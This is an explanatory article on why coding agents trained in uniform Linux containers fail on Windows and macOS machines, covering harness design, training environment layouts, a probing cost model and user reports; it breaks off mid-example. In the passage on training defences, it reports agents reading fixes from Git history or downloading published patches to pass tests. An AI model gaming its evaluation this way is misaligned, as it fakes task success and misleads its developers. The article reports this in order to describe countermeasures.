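# Environment assumptions that make coding agents fail on unfamiliar machines

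## Coding agents and the machines they expect

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, such as a bug to fix, and the agent carries it out on a computer, which may be the programmer's own laptop or a disposable Linux machine with every needed tool already installed. Developers train coding agents largely on disposable machines like these. An agent that fixes a bug there in four steps can take a dozen steps on a Windows laptop before it reaches the bug, and sometimes it never reaches it.

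### How an agent works

The model in a coding agent produces only text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. A separate program, the harness (some writers say "scaffold"), gives the model its prompt and tools, runs its commands and returns the output. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

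*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex's harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a short description of the machine and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final answer or a tool call. Codex's basic tool, `shell`, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of 2026 lecture slides from UT Austin, shows a single step in which the model outputs the command `pytest -q`, the harness checks that its policy allows the command, the operating system runs it, and the harness adds the line "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s" to the model's context.

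The model's information about a machine comes from its training, its prompt, or the output of commands it has already run. The prompt often contributes little. Codex's description of the machine consists of the current folder and the name of the user's shell. A separate message covers file permissions and network access in the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex runs shell commands. Neither gives the Python version or the installed tools, so the model has to learn these from command output, including errors. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that returns errors to the model as ordinary output, so a failed command does not end the run. The harness also sends a reminder if the model keeps issuing the identical call.

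A shell is the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs. Linux machines usually have Bash, recent Macs have zsh, and Windows has PowerShell, whose syntax is quite different. A test runner, usually pytest for Python, finds and runs a project's tests. A continuous integration (CI) runner is a machine that automatically builds and tests code after each change. A container is an isolated, reproducible software environment that starts from a stored image. According to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), containers suit coding agents because the same image gives the same environment on different hardware, containers start faster than full virtual machines, and an agent can run code in them repeatedly and safely.

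Developers train agents by two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it reproduces recorded examples such as transcripts of successful repairs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training strengthens whatever it did on the attempts that earned a reward. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that for code the reward can be as simple as whether the tests pass. Such a reward does not depend on why a command worked. If every training environment (a container, a task and an automatic check of success) keeps the project in the same folder, going straight to that folder always works and saves a step, and the model earns no extra reward for looking first.

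### What stays the same in training

An environment convention is a fact about the machine that stays the same across training environments. The conventions at issue fall into eight kinds.

- File layout and preset paths. The container recipe in *daVinci-Env* (2026), a project that generates training environments in bulk, copies each repository to `/testbed`. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope has agents explore the same folder when it runs SWE-bench, a standard benchmark of bug reports from real Python projects.
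- Operating system and shell. Most benchmarks and tool interfaces for software agents remain Linux-centric, as Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OS-BENCH*, observe. Of the four harnesses they compare, three give the model Bash and one gives it PowerShell.
- Language version and environment manager. An environment manager keeps separate Python versions and packages apart on one machine. The recipe in *daVinci-Env* uses one of these, conda, and activates the project's environment whenever a shell starts, so that `python` means the right Python without further thought.
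- Installed test runner. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), a benchmark of code migration, adds a separate installation step for projects that use pytest, so that the container will not lack it.
- Permissions. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which has agents build whole projects, the agent is root, the Linux administrator account, and the prompt encourages it to install whatever is missing. Many office laptops give their users no such rights.
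- Network access. *ICAE-Bench* provides a connection while the agent works and guarantees none during the final check. Codex has the network off by default, according to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025).
- Terminal behaviour. Some commands open long output in a pager, a program that shows one screenful and waits for a key press. An agent that sends no key press can hang there. The example settings for CooperBench, a benchmark for teams of agents, replace the pager with `cat`, which prints everything at once.
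- Tool output format. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) reports that the Qwen and Gemma models had trouble with one way of printing test results. The researchers switched to plain PASS and FAIL.

### One failing test on two machines

The following case is invented, but the programs do print these error messages. A developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a small Python project that reads settings files. The project needs only Python's standard library and a test runner.

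In a prepared Linux container, the agent starts with `cd /testbed && python -m pytest tests/test_config.py`. The `&&` makes Bash run the second command only if the first succeeds. Pytest prints "1 failed, 11 passed", along with the value the test expected and the value it got. The agent reads the top of the source file with `sed -n '1,80p' settings.py`, changes a line and runs the tests again, and all 12 pass. The opening line depends on a particular folder, shell, Python version and test runner, all of which the container provides.

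The same request might instead be made on a Windows laptop that has PowerShell 5.1, Python 3.8 and 3.12, and no pytest. The laptop is on a company network that lets traffic out only through a proxy, an intermediary server. The harness starts in the project's folder but passes on only the request.

1. `cd /testbed && python -m pytest tests/test_config.py`. PowerShell prints "The token '&&' is not a valid statement separator in this version" and runs neither half. The wording gives away the shell, so the agent can send the two commands separately.

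2. `cd /testbed`. The result is "Cannot find path 'C:\testbed' because it does not exist." The drive letter confirms Windows. `Get-Location` and `Get-ChildItem` then print the current folder and its contents, and the project turns out to be there already.

3. `python -m pytest tests/test_config.py`. This gives "C:\Python38\python.exe: No module named pytest". The message contains two facts, and the one that matters later is easy to skip: `python` on this laptop means version 3.8. Installing pytest is the obvious next move, though not the only one. In a run that *SWE-MeM* (2026) summarises, an agent working on the web framework Django met the same missing module and went looking for Django's own test command.

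4. `python -m pip install pytest`. Pip, Python's package installer, tries several times and ends with "No matching distribution found for pytest". Read alone, that line suggests that no such package exists. The useful clue sits higher up, in warnings that contain "getaddrinfo failed": the laptop could not look up the package server's address. The agent now needs the address of the proxy. Browsers on this laptop get it from an automatic configuration script, which pip ignores. The agent can track the script down in the Windows registry or ask the developer, and then repeat the installation with pip's `--proxy` option.

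5. `python -m pytest tests/test_config.py` again. Pytest starts, then stops with "No module named 'tomllib'". This looks like the error in step 3 and invites the same response, but `tomllib` has been part of Python itself since version 3.11. The package is not missing; the agent is using the wrong Python. A hasty agent might rewrite the project to import a substitute, and so change code that was correct. `py --list` shows both versions.

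6. `py -3.12 -m pytest tests/test_config.py`. Version 3.12 has no pytest either, so the agent repeats the installation there, through the proxy. The tests finally run: 1 failed, 11 passed.

7. `sed -n '1,80p' settings.py`. PowerShell prints "The term 'sed' is not recognized", and `Get-Content settings.py -TotalCount 80` does the job.

The fix is the same one-line change as before. Everything up to step 6 was repository setup, which means installing dependencies and configuring a machine until a project builds and its tests run. A prompt in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), written for an agent whose only job is setup, counts a result of "4 failed, 128 passed" as complete success because the tests ran, but counts a missing module as unfinished setup. Step 5 is dangerous because an agent can mistake a setup fault for an ordinary test failure and start editing code.

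Tang and colleagues searched logs of 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Operational errors, such as malformed commands and wrong paths, occurred in 2.87% of 16,118 episodes. Where the log shows how such an episode ended, the agent had corrected itself in 20.21% of cases, compared with 2.99% for problems of all kinds. The researchers attribute the difference to immediate feedback from the shell. The count excludes mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained, so both the errors and the recoveries are probably more common than these figures suggest.

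*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 attempts at bug-fixing tasks and found 9,595 commands that relied on a false assumption. When agents recovered, they took a median of three steps. In 30.3% of the traceable episodes, the agent never retried the command and the run eventually failed. Files and paths accounted for 43.3% of the false assumptions, and Python modules and symbols for 41.9%. Only four commands involved the wrong version of Python or of a dependency. Benchmark tasks of this type normally come in containers with suitable versions already installed, so agents have few chances to get the version wrong. The low count therefore doesn't show that problems caused by having two Pythons installed are rare on laptops.

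### Habit, missing information or difficulty

The `/testbed` in the agent's first command looks like a habit the model learned because it worked in training. Nothing in the request or on the laptop suggests that path.

The pip problem looks more like missing information. The harness could have given the agent the proxy's address, along with the shell, the folder and the Python installations. Codex's standard description would have included the shell and the folder, which is enough information to avoid the first two errors, but it would not have helped with the other two.

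The agent may also fail because the laptop is hard to work on. A competent programmer using it for the first time would also run into the proxy, and might lose half an hour to the two Python installations. If such newcomers fail as often as the agent does, there is no reason to blame its training.

These explanations predict different things.

| Observation | Learned habit | Missing information | Difficulty |
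|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong commands themselves | Repeat training conventions, such as `/testbed` | Reasonable guesses | Reasonable, and often correct as far as they go |
| The prompt states the missing fact | Partial help; old commands may return | The failure goes away | Little changes |
| A competent newcomer tries the same machine | Succeeds after a few checks | Gets stuck until someone supplies the fact | Struggles too |
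| The same model trains on varied machines | The failure shrinks | Helps only where the fact is there to find | Little changes |

Stating the fact in the prompt is the cheapest of these tests, and Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, ran it on seven models. They took tasks that an agent had solved in a terminal, identified an assumption behind the successful run (that a certain folder was writable, say) and altered the machine so that the assumption no longer held. Each model attempted the original task, the altered one, and the altered one with the change stated in the instructions but no advice on what to do about it. If P is the share of attempts that succeed, then

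recovery fraction = (P_disclosed − P_altered) / (P_original − P_altered).

A value of 1 means stating the change restored all the lost performance, and 0 means it made no difference. Across 140 task pairs, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when the machine changed. Stating the change recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% depending on the model.

That is good evidence that information matters, but it probably overstates how much of the problem is missing information in the strict sense. The agents could discover the altered fact, and they mostly did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. In many runs, Grok-4.20 therefore had evidence of the change but did not act on it. A learned habit would produce this pattern,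 but so would weaker reasoning in general. Only the last test in the table, retraining the same model on varied machines, can separate the two. Difficulty could also explain some of the failures, because Singh and colleagues kept an altered task only if GPT-5.5 solved it at least once in eight attempts, which excludes impossible tasks but not hard ones.

Some evidence about Windows comes from outside such experiments. OpenAI introduced GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max in November 2025 as the first model it had trained to operate in Windows environments, so earlier Codex models reached Windows users without that training. *RepoLaunch* (2026), which tests agents on Windows bug-fixing tasks, reports that the code changes looked relatively easy on an initial look and mostly involved converting Unix file paths and Bash commands to their Windows equivalents. An agent that fails one of these tasks is therefore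 unlikely to have failed because the programming was too hard.

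## What training containers hold constant

The `/testbed` folder that the agent looked for on the Windows laptop goes back to SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench first ran each task's tests in conda environments on the user's own machine, which its maintainers expected to give consistent scores. According to SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024), results still varied with the platform and the user's configuration, even after an update that specified package versions. In June 2024 the maintainers moved each task into its own image for Docker, a widely used program for building and running containers. This removed the same differences between machines that trouble coding agents.

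### The SWE-bench layout

Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, published the build scripts that SWE-bench's code generates for one Django task.

1. They start from Ubuntu 22.04, a version of Linux, and install conda in `/opt/miniconda3`.
2. They create a conda environment named `testbed` with Python 3.6 and install the packages Django needs.
3. They make `/testbed` the working directory and add a line to the shell's startup file that activates the `testbed` environment.
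4. They copy Django into `/testbed`, return it to the version that had the bug, delete the link to the online repository and install Django itself.

SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* divides the images into three layers: a common base, about 60 environment images and one image for each task. Tasks from the same project share most of their setup, so the 850 Django tasks need only 12 environment images.

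The Python version changes from task to task. For example, a Django bug from 2015 runs on Python 3.5, and several versions of matplotlib run on 3.8. But the right environment is always active, so an agent could work through all 2,294 tasks without needing to know which Python it was using, which was the fact that mattered most on the laptop.

Later training sets reused much of this layout. *Skywork-SWE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) also creates a conda environment named `testbed` and copies each project into `/testbed`. A test script in the dataset *Active SWE* changes to `/testbed` and then runs with package downloads switched off. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training agents by reinforcement learning, drew its tasks from the daVinci-Env collection and inherited `/testbed` from it. Reusing tested scripts is sensible engineering, but it also means that a model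 trained on several of these sets finds the project in the same place every time, even though different teams built the sets.

### What later designs fix and vary

Skywork-SWE comes closest to using a single configuration for every task. Zeng and colleagues wanted thousands of tasks and judged that writing setup commands for each project would take too much work. Every task therefore gets Python 3.9 and the same basic system packages, sequence of install commands and pytest command.

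Of 146,568 candidate tasks, the researchers discarded 123,179 (84%) because they failed to install with the predefined commands. Running the tests eliminated another 13,220, which left 10,169 tasks from 2,531 projects. This filter probably matters as much as the configuration. A project that needs a newer Python or an unusual build step is likely to fail a standard installation, so the model never trains on it. The remaining projects still vary a good deal in their code, but much less in their setup requirements.

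*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) allows more variety, with 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. A separate agent worked out how to install and test each project. Languages with many projects get several base images, such as Java's for versions 11, 17 and 21 of its development kit. The template for these images still specifies Linux on x86-64 processors and a working directory called `/workspace`. Each finished image contains all the project's dependencies, so the tests can run without installing anything over the network. The design doesn't forbid agents from installing packages, but they seldom have a reason to.

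Here too, most projects that were hard to set up dropped out. The setup agent had one attempt per project and succeeded on about 20% of them. It often failed because of problems that a programmer also runs into on a new laptop, such as an incompatible language version, missing system libraries and private package servers that required a password.

For *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 languages. Every environment starts from the same base image. Before the model in training begins a task, an agent has already added the dependencies that the project declares.

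Du and colleagues varied the harness, which most such projects keep fixed. They trained the same starting model in three separate runs, using OpenHands SDK, Claude Code and OpenCode, so each resulting model was trained with only one harness. Their containers restrict network access and already include the packages needed for grading.

| Environment design | Fixed across tasks | Varied across tasks |
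|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, containers since 2024 | Ubuntu 22.04; `/testbed`; conda environment `testbed`, already active | Python version, packages, test command; 12 projects |
| Skywork-SWE, by Zeng and colleagues | The SWE-bench layout, plus Python 3.9, one install recipe and one pytest command | Project packages; 2,531 projects |
| SWE-rebench V2, by Badertdinov and colleagues | Linux on x86-64; `/workspace`; dependencies already installed; a single container | 20 languages, their versions, test runners; 3,617 projects |
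| CodeMidas, by Ye and colleagues | Base image; dependencies already installed | 23 languages, packages, build tools; 3,185 codebases |
| LEGO-RL, by Du and colleagues | `/testbed`; restricted network; hidden Git history; grading packages included | Projects and packages; the harness varies only between training runs |

The differences in the right-hand column are mostly between software projects. None of the five designs includes a documented Windows or macOS machine, and in all five the project is already installed when the agent starts.

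Companies that train the largest models usually publish less about their environments, but *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's platform for running agents in detail. In a single week, the platform's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, each containing a task's code and its particular dependencies. The platform can also run complete virtual machines, such as Android ones, and sets network access for each task. In one example session, the agent works as root and can reach Python's package server but not JavaScript's. The platform's environments vary far more than those in the public training sets, but it is unclear how much of that variety involves the conventions discussed here, because two images can contain different libraries and still have the same shell and folders. DeepSeek's lightweight virtual machines used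 just two base images for 53,590 workspaces.

### Why builders want constancy

Training containers hold the environment constant mainly to keep the reward accurate. In reinforcement learning, grading a correct solution as wrong trains the model to avoid it. The code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* shows how easily this could happen. The grader takes the part of the test log between two fixed markers, runs a parser written for that kind of output, and looks up each required test by name. In the standard mode, if a test that the fix should repair is missing from the parsed results, the grader counts it as failed. A correct fix would therefore receive no reward if the test runner on some machine printed its results in an unexpected format.

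Before training, builders check whether a task's results change between runs. Ye and colleagues run each task in six fresh containers. The two with the unfinished code must fail, and the four with a known solution must pass. Badertdinov and colleagues run each task three times and discard any whose results change.

Careful preparation does seem to help. Ye and colleagues also trained their model on about 8,000 tasks without the cleaning, consistency checks or later filtering. It then solved 17.1% of DeepSWE, a bug-repair benchmark, compared with 19.1% after training on 3,000 prepared tasks and 21.7% after training on all 5,545. The comparison changes several steps at once, so it does not isolate the effect of stable environments.

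Rewards can be reproducible, however, with less uniformity than these training sets have. Each task has to give the same result every time, but different tasks can run on quite different machines. One might have its project in `/testbed` and another in a folder whose name contains a space. Uniformity across tasks mainly saves work and storage. Epoch AI cut the total size of SWE-bench's images from 684 to 67 GiB, in part by moving more of the setup into layers that tasks share. More varied images would take up more space, and somebody would have to build and test each variant.

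Preparing images in advance also saves time. In tests by Du and colleagues, a prebuilt image reduced the median time to set up a container from 36.2 seconds to 1.04. The saving is small compared with the average attempt, which lasts 15 minutes, but it adds up over a training run. With 2,699 tasks, eight attempts at each and three passes through the set, 35 seconds per attempt comes to more than 600 hours of container time. As with rewards, this only requires the images to be ready in advance, and they can still differ from one another.

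The third reason is to stop agents from finding the answer, which is harder to reconcile with variety. A task made from an old bug has a published fix, and an agent that finds it can pass the tests without solving anything. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues recorded agents reading the answer in the project's Git history at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%, and downloading the published fix at a rate of 1.9%. They now collapse the history into a single commit while the agent works and control its network access with a firewall it cannot modify. Ye and colleagues delete compiled files and cached copies that might contain the removed code. Randomly opening the network to make training more realistic would let agents download fixes again. Permissions set for each task, as on DeepSeek's platform, are a compromise that exposes the agent to networks that behave differently, but only within limits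 the builder considers safe.

### When checking pays

Keeping training containers constant also affects probing, which means checking a fact about the machine before relying on it. Suppose an agent can check its Python version before running the tests. Let *p* be the share of episodes in which the version differs from the one the model expects. Let *L* be the loss in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent acts on a wrong assumption. Let *c* be the loss from checking, also in points, which occurs because checking uses steps and context that the agent may need later.

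An agent that never checks loses *L* in a share *p* of episodes, or *pL* on average. An agent that always checks loses *c*, provided that the check reveals every difference and the agent then acts correctly. Checking therefore pays when

*pL* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/*L*.

Take *c* = 0.5 points and *L* = 20 points, figures chosen only for illustration. The break-even share is 0.5/20, or 2.5%.

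| Share of episodes in which the fact differs (*p*) | Average loss without checking (*pL*) | Cost of checking (*c*) | Net gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 0.5 points | −0.5 points |
| 2.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0 |
| 30% | 6 points | 0.5 points | +5.5 points |

If every project is in `/testbed`, *p* is zero for the project's location, and looking for it is a small waste. If a model learns not to look and is then used on machines where *p* is 30%, it will save half a point by not looking but lose six points.

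One command can also reveal several facts. If the losses are small enough to add up, a combined check is worthwhile when the sum of *pL* over those facts exceeds *c*. Suppose five facts each differ in 1% of episodes, and the agent loses 20 points for each one it gets wrong. Each fact is below the 2.5% threshold, but together they lose the agent one point per episode on average, which is twice *c*. A training set could therefore make probing worthwhile by changing enough conventions, even if it changed each one rarely.

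The loss *L* depends on what happens after a mistake. When the agent on the laptop tried to enter `/testbed`, the error message named the missing path immediately. Suppose agents recover from 90% of such mistakes at a cost of 1 point in wasted steps, and lose the full 20 points in the other 10%. Then

*L* = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 points.

The break-even share rises to about 17%, and at *p* = 30% the gain from checking shrinks from 5.5 points to less than 0.4. If every recovery succeeded and lost only 0.4 points, checking would not improve results even on machines where the fact was always different. The agent would do better to try the usual command and read the error.

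So an agent that doesn't check its environment is not necessarily making a mistake. Checks are most valuable when a wrong assumption would produce a misleading error or no error at all, as when the old Python version made a standard module look like a missing package. A 90% recovery rate isn't guaranteed either, since in some of the runs that Shan and colleagues examined, the agent never retried the failed command.

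### From a constant fact to a learned habit

How strongly training discourages probing depends on *c*, which may be very small. Du and colleagues have the model attempt each task eight times and give each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training strengthens or weakens the behaviour in attempt *i* according to its advantage,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation + a tiny constant).

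The formula has no term for the number of steps. If half of the attempts check the Python version, find the usual one, and pass as often as the other half, training favours neither half on average. A check does harm only if it distracts the model or helps to exhaust its budget. The budgets were generous, with 200,000 tokens of context in LEGO-RL and up to 500 turns in CodeMidas. With budgets this large, training on a constant machine doesn't reward checking but does little to discourage it, so a model that already checks might well continue. A tight limit on steps or a bonus for short solutions would discourage checking more.

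The calculation applies even less directly to Skywork-SWE, which Zeng and colleagues trained by supervised fine-tuning on 8,209 successful transcripts from other models. It learned to copy the steps in those transcripts, whether that meant looking around before acting or going straight to `/testbed`, even when a step hadn't helped.

Documents about training environments can show that a fact was constant, but not that a model came to depend on it. These models had also read a great deal about other operating systems and project layouts before their agent training, and training in unchanging containers does not necessarily erase that knowledge.

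Published measurements of behaviour don't show whether agents stop checking their environment during training, because they mostly concern code. In Ye and colleagues' training run, the average number of times an agent read or searched the codebase before its first edit rose from 27.2 to 40.1. Du and colleagues, using the OpenHands harness, found that the number of files opened before the first edit rose from 3.5 to 6.9. The calculation would predict these increases, since the code differs in every task and reading it is always useful. Among attempts that included a failed command, the share that went on to solve the task rose only from 63.9% to 66.8%. Neither team reports how often its agents checked the operating system, the shell or the Python version. Counting those commands at the beginning and end of training would take little work and would show whether the agents had stopped checking.

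## User reports from Windows and macOS

Training documents don't establish whether agents stop checking which shell they are using. Users' complaints are better evidence because they include commands that agents sent to unfamiliar machines. Most of the complaints are about four products on Windows: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), and Antigravity (Google's agent-based editor).

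### What Windows users describe

In *Long-term Windows terminal issues*, a user of Cursor's June 2025 build described an agent that hung, sent incorrect commands and kept trying to repair them. These failures also led the model to conclude that files or folders didn't exist, or to see faults where there were none. It made the same mistake with files blocked by Cursor's ignore settings, treating those it couldn't open as missing. This is worse than a wasted step because an agent that believes a file is missing has no reason to look for it again.

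Other users mostly complain about retries. An undated Codex thread, *Codex agent executes many incorrect terminal commands*, describes an agent that tried `grep`, a Unix search tool that Windows lacks, and sometimes needed more than five attempts to find a working command. It used Bash in some chats and PowerShell in others. *When the Cursor IDE invokes the terminal on its own* reports that the agent in Cursor's October 2025 build joined commands with `&&`, got an error and corrected itself. The user estimated that the second attempt was about 80% accurate. If it also failed, the agent stopped testing its code in the terminal. The user did not have this trouble under WSL2, the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux inside Windows.

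Agents sometimes repeat a shell error after correcting it. In *Windows 11: Git commit fails first in Cursor*, a user running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor's February 2026 build reported that the agent began every commit with a heredoc, Bash's notation for typing several lines of text into a command. PowerShell rejected it, and the agent then ran `git add` and `git commit` separately, which worked, but it tried the heredoc again at the next commit. An undated Antigravity thread, *The antigravity custom powershell causes the agent to make all sorts of errors*, describes the same cycle. In *Powershell support in Cursor*, Wollack reported that agents in a January 2026 build consistently got their first command wrong by using Bash syntax. A wrong first command may only mean that the model wasn't told which shell it was using. Repeating the error after correcting it is better evidence of habit, because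 the correction is normally still in the model's context.

Several users had told the agent which shell to use. In *Agents ignore rule to use Powershell commands and default to Linux*, a user of Cursor's September 2025 build complained that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 didn't follow a standing rule to use PowerShell syntax. In an undated Copilot discussion, *Copilot generates bash commands when I am using powershell on windows*, a user had written detailed instructions forbidding `&&`, but Copilot followed them only after the user copied them into a file in the repository. The model may never have received the original instructions, and users generally can't check whether it did.

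These threads cannot show how often agents fail on Windows. Cursor's support staff told Wollack of "a few similar reports", but those could come from a thousand sessions or from ten million, and people whose commands work rarely post about it. A count of complaints also cannot show whether one product is better than another, or whether a product has improved, because the number of users varies too. The threads are useful for their exact commands and error messages, which make it possible to work out what went wrong.

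### Why Bash commands fail on Windows

Windows includes two shells, Command Prompt (`cmd`) and Windows PowerShell 5.1. PowerShell 7 has to be installed separately. Many developers also have Git Bash, which comes with Git for Windows and provides Bash and common Unix tools compiled for Windows.

| Command or fact | PowerShell 5.1 | PowerShell 7 | Git Bash | WSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test && npm run build` | Syntax error; nothing runs | Works | Works | Works if Node.js is installed in Linux |
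| `export DEBUG=1` | Not recognized | Not recognized | Works | Works |
| `grep -n TODO app.py` | Usually not found | Usually not found | Works | Works |
| Path to `C:\work` | `C:\work` | `C:\work` | `/c/work` | `/mnt/c/work` |
| Python normally used | Windows | Windows | Windows | Linux |

Anthropic tells people installing Claude Code that the `&&` error means they are in PowerShell, not Command Prompt. Users often recommend a semicolon instead, and *Cursor AI Uses Incorrect Command Separator in Agent Mode on PowerShell* asks Cursor to make the substitution automatically. But a semicolon runs the second command even if the first has failed, so automatic substitution would sometimes replace a harmless error with a destructive one. For example, if the `build` folder is missing, `cd build; Remove-Item *` deletes files from the current folder. In PowerShell 5.1, `cd build; if ($?) { Remove-Item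 * }` is a closer equivalent to `&&`.

Some commands fail without making it clear that the shell is the cause. The user with the September 2025 Cursor build objected to `curl -s` followed by a web address. In PowerShell 5.1, `curl` is an alias for `Invoke-WebRequest`, which interprets `-s` as short for `-SessionVariable`. It uses the web address as the variable's name and then prompts for the missing address, so an agent that can't respond may hang. PowerShell 7 dropped that alias, so the same command runs the real `curl` that comes with current versions of Windows.

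Quoting causes similar confusion. `python -c 'print("hi")'` is valid in both Bash and PowerShell, but PowerShell 5.1 drops the inner quotation marks when it starts Python. Python receives `print(hi)` and reports that the name `hi` is not defined, so an agent may start debugging Python code that was correct. PowerShell 7.3 and later pass the quotation marks through. PowerShell also has its own notation for multi-line text, the here-string. An undated post, *Github Copilot's problem with Powershell Here-strings*, describes the terminal hanging when Copilot used one, because line breaks were lost and PowerShell kept waiting for the closing mark.

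Windows shells can interpret paths in ways an agent doesn't expect, which can lead it to conclude wrongly that a file is missing. If an agent runs `cat C:\work\app.py` in Git Bash, Bash treats the backslashes as escape characters, so `cat` looks for `C:workapp.py` and reports "No such file or directory" even though the file exists. Git Bash can also alter correct Unix paths. In `docker run -w /app node`, it changes `/app` to something like `C:/Program Files/Git/app` before Docker receives it. In Command Prompt, running `cd D:\work` from drive C prints no error but doesn't switch to drive D.

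Windows text files traditionally end each line with two characters, carriage return and line feed, while Linux uses only the line feed. An editing tool that searches for an exact match across several lines can miss text that looks identical on screen. If the agent rewrites the file with Linux endings, Git may show every line as changed. A shell script with Windows endings can fail in WSL with "bad interpreter", because Linux treats the carriage return as part of the interpreter's name. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) lists a December 2025 fix that preserved Windows line endings when Codex applied an edit, and the reversal of that fix later that month.

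Text encoding differs too. In PowerShell 5.1, redirecting output with `>` normally writes UTF-16, which programs expecting UTF-8 may read as garbage. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code had this problem until version 2.1.214. Before then, accented or non-Latin characters could also turn into question marks when piped to another program, and Python scripts could crash when printing them.

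Encoding may also explain an error in Cursor's January 2026 build. *PowerShell in Cursor is consistently broken* reports repeated "The string is missing the terminator" errors, often with long paths that contained non-ASCII characters. PowerShell 5.1 reads a script without an encoding marker in the machine's older encoding. UTF-8 stores the Russian letter Г as the bytes D0 and 93, and in the older Russian encoding 93 is a curly quotation mark, which PowerShell accepts as the end of a string. A user folder called `Георгий` would end the string early and leave the real closing mark unmatched. The thread doesn't show which characters were in the path, so this is only a plausible cause. The failing line was in a temporary script that Cursor had generated, apparently to save the shell's state, so the model probably didn't write it.

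WSL and Git Bash remove most of the syntax errors, but they aren't interchangeable. Git Bash normally runs the Python and packages installed in Windows. WSL has its own, so a package installed in Windows will be missing there, and tests that pass in WSL show only that the code works on Linux. An agent also has to start WSL correctly. `wsl grep -n TODO app.py` runs one command and returns, while `wsl` alone opens a session that stays open. *Cursor Agent consitently fails to run unix commands*, an undated thread, describes Cursor hanging when asked to run `wsl` first, possibly for this reason. A standing rule to do the same later seemed to help.

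On Windows, the command `bash` can start either Git Bash or WSL. In *Agent command execution uses WSL instead of the Windows default integrated terminal*, a user of Cursor 3.0.16 chose Git Bash but got WSL. Support staff suggested running `uname -a`, which prints a name beginning with `MINGW64_NT` in Git Bash and one containing `microsoft-standard-WSL2` in WSL.

### How macOS differs from Linux

None of these threads describes an agent failing on a Mac's own commands. macOS is similar enough to Linux that most of an agent's usual commands work, as does `&&`. The remaining differences are smaller and sometimes harder to notice.

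The standard example is `sed`, which edits text from the command line. Linux has the GNU version and macOS has the BSD version. On Linux, `sed -i 's/old/new/' settings.py` changes the file in place. The macOS version requires a backup suffix after `-i`, so it treats the substitution as the suffix and the file name as the editing command. It then reports an "unterminated substitute pattern", which is misleading because the pattern is correct. Adding `-e` before the pattern makes the command succeed, but leaves a stray backup called `settings.py-e`. The form `sed -i.bak 's/old/new/' settings.py` works on both systems.

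Other GNU features are missing. The macOS `grep` has no `-P` option for Perl-style patterns, and many Macs lack `timeout`, which stops a command after a set period. Homebrew, a popular package manager for Macs, can install `timeout` under its usual name, but it installs GNU `sed` and `grep` as `gsed` and `ggrep`. An agent that installs one of these and repeats its original command therefore gets the same error.

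Apple still bundles Bash 3.2, a release line from 2006, because it avoids the licence used by later versions. A script that begins with `#!/bin/bash` runs in this version even if the user has installed a newer one elsewhere, so `declare -A`, which creates a table of named values, fails. Commands typed in the terminal go to zsh, where `pip install requests[socks]` stops with "no matches found" because zsh treats the square brackets as a file pattern. Bash would normally pass them on unchanged. Quoting the package name works in both shells.

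Mac file systems, like Windows, usually ignore capitalization in file names. If a JavaScript file imports `./Settings` and the actual file is `settings.js`, the program can run on the Mac, where the agent sees no error, and then fail on a Linux CI runner. If a repository contains both `Readme.md` and `README.md`, Linux keeps both files, but a Mac folder that ignores capitalization can hold only one.

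Apple's current Macs use ARM chips, while many Linux containers, including all those in SWE-rebench V2, are built for x86-64. Docker on a Mac can emulate x86-64, but the containers run more slowly. Compiled Python packages can fail with an "incompatible architecture" error if they and Python are built for different chips. Homebrew uses `/opt/homebrew` on ARM Macs and `/usr/local` on Intel ones. A harness that starts a shell without the user's startup files may omit the Homebrew folder from `PATH`, the list of places where the shell looks for programs. An installed tool then appears to be missing, and reinstalling it doesn't help.

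### Model habits and harness bugs

A user sees only that "the agent" ran a bad command, whether the model wrote it or the harness altered it. Antigravity produced an unusually clear harness bug. In the undated thread *Windows: Terminal commands fail due to macOS sandbox-exec*, written after Gemini 3.1 appeared, a Windows 11 user asked the agent for the Python version. The command that reached PowerShell was:

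`sandbox-exec -f C:\Users\...\antigravity-sandbox.sb /bin/bash -c 'python --version'`

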